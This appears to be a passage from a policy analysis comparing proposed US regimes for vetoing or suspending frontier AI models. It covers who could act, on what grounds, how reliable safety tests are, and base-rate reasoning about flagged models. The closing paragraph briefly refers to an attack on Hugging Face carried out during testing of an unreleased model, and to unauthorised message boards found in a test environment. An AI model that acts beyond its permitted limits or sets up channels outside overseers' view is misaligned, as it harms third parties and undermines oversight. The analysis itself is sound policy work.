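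The case for Anthropic's position is that publicity may not be enough. Suppose CAISI reports that a model needs another month of work on its safeguards, while a competitor plans to release a similar model next week. The developer may well accept bad press rather than lose customers. OpenAI's blueprint would add some commercial pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. It would also keep companies liable for severe harm, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes in its commentary that the blueprint states this only as a principle.

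The FRONTIER Act would create a narrower power than Anthropic's. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could restrict a model on this ground only through these orders.

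MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a more demanding bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Before releasing a powerful model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill went to two House committees.

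| | Who could act | What would justify action | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Any of four violations | Fine the developer, ban further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models in use | Legislators could bar it from using its own view of the risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, but only to advise | Release of one of the most capable models | Recommend safeguards | The developer decides |
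| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend development, release or internal use | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; court review |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Planned release or substantial modification of a covered model | Make recommendations that the developer must generally follow | 30 days, with one extension; developer may release if the review is late |

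### Whether the tests could support a veto

A government that blocks a model should have good evidence that the model is dangerous, and current tests often cannot provide it. Anthropic could not always tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds for biological risk, and the UK AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed in attacking a well-defended network.

Even a fairly accurate test can be a poor basis for a ban if dangerous models are rare. Suppose officials test 50 models, one of which is dangerous, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag about five safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones, so a flagged model has about a one in six chance of being dangerous. A permanent ban would be hard to defend on that evidence, but a 45-day suspension for closer testing might be reasonable, because the harm from delaying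 five safe models for six weeks could be small compared with a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act's standard for verifiers raises a harder measurement problem. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pass if the chance of that catastrophe was below 2%. One competent verifier might estimate 1% and another 4%, and no existing test could settle which was right. The result would then depend on the verifier's assumptions, which is another reason to prevent developers from choosing a lenient verifier.

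The objection is much weaker against the rest of Anthropic's list. Three of its four violations concern whether somebody did the evaluation properly. An official does not need a reliable test for biological weapons to see that an evaluator had only two days with a model or owned shares in the company. Legislators could let officials act on those three grounds now, and on test results only where the tests are better, perhaps starting with cyberattacks. A developer could still release a dangerous model that had passed a thorough but mistaken evaluation.

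A model that passes a weak test may also be unsafe. People who think mistakes would do little harm and be easy to reverse will want officials to prove danger before acting, while people who think a single mistake could kill thousands will want the developer to prove safety first. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but until they exist legislators have to decide which side carries the burden of proof.

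A veto on releases would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test and involved an unreleased model. CAISI's review under the blueprint might not have started by then. A verifier already examining OpenAI's test environment might have noticed the unauthorised message boards in May, but only if it had asked for the right records and OpenAI had kept them.
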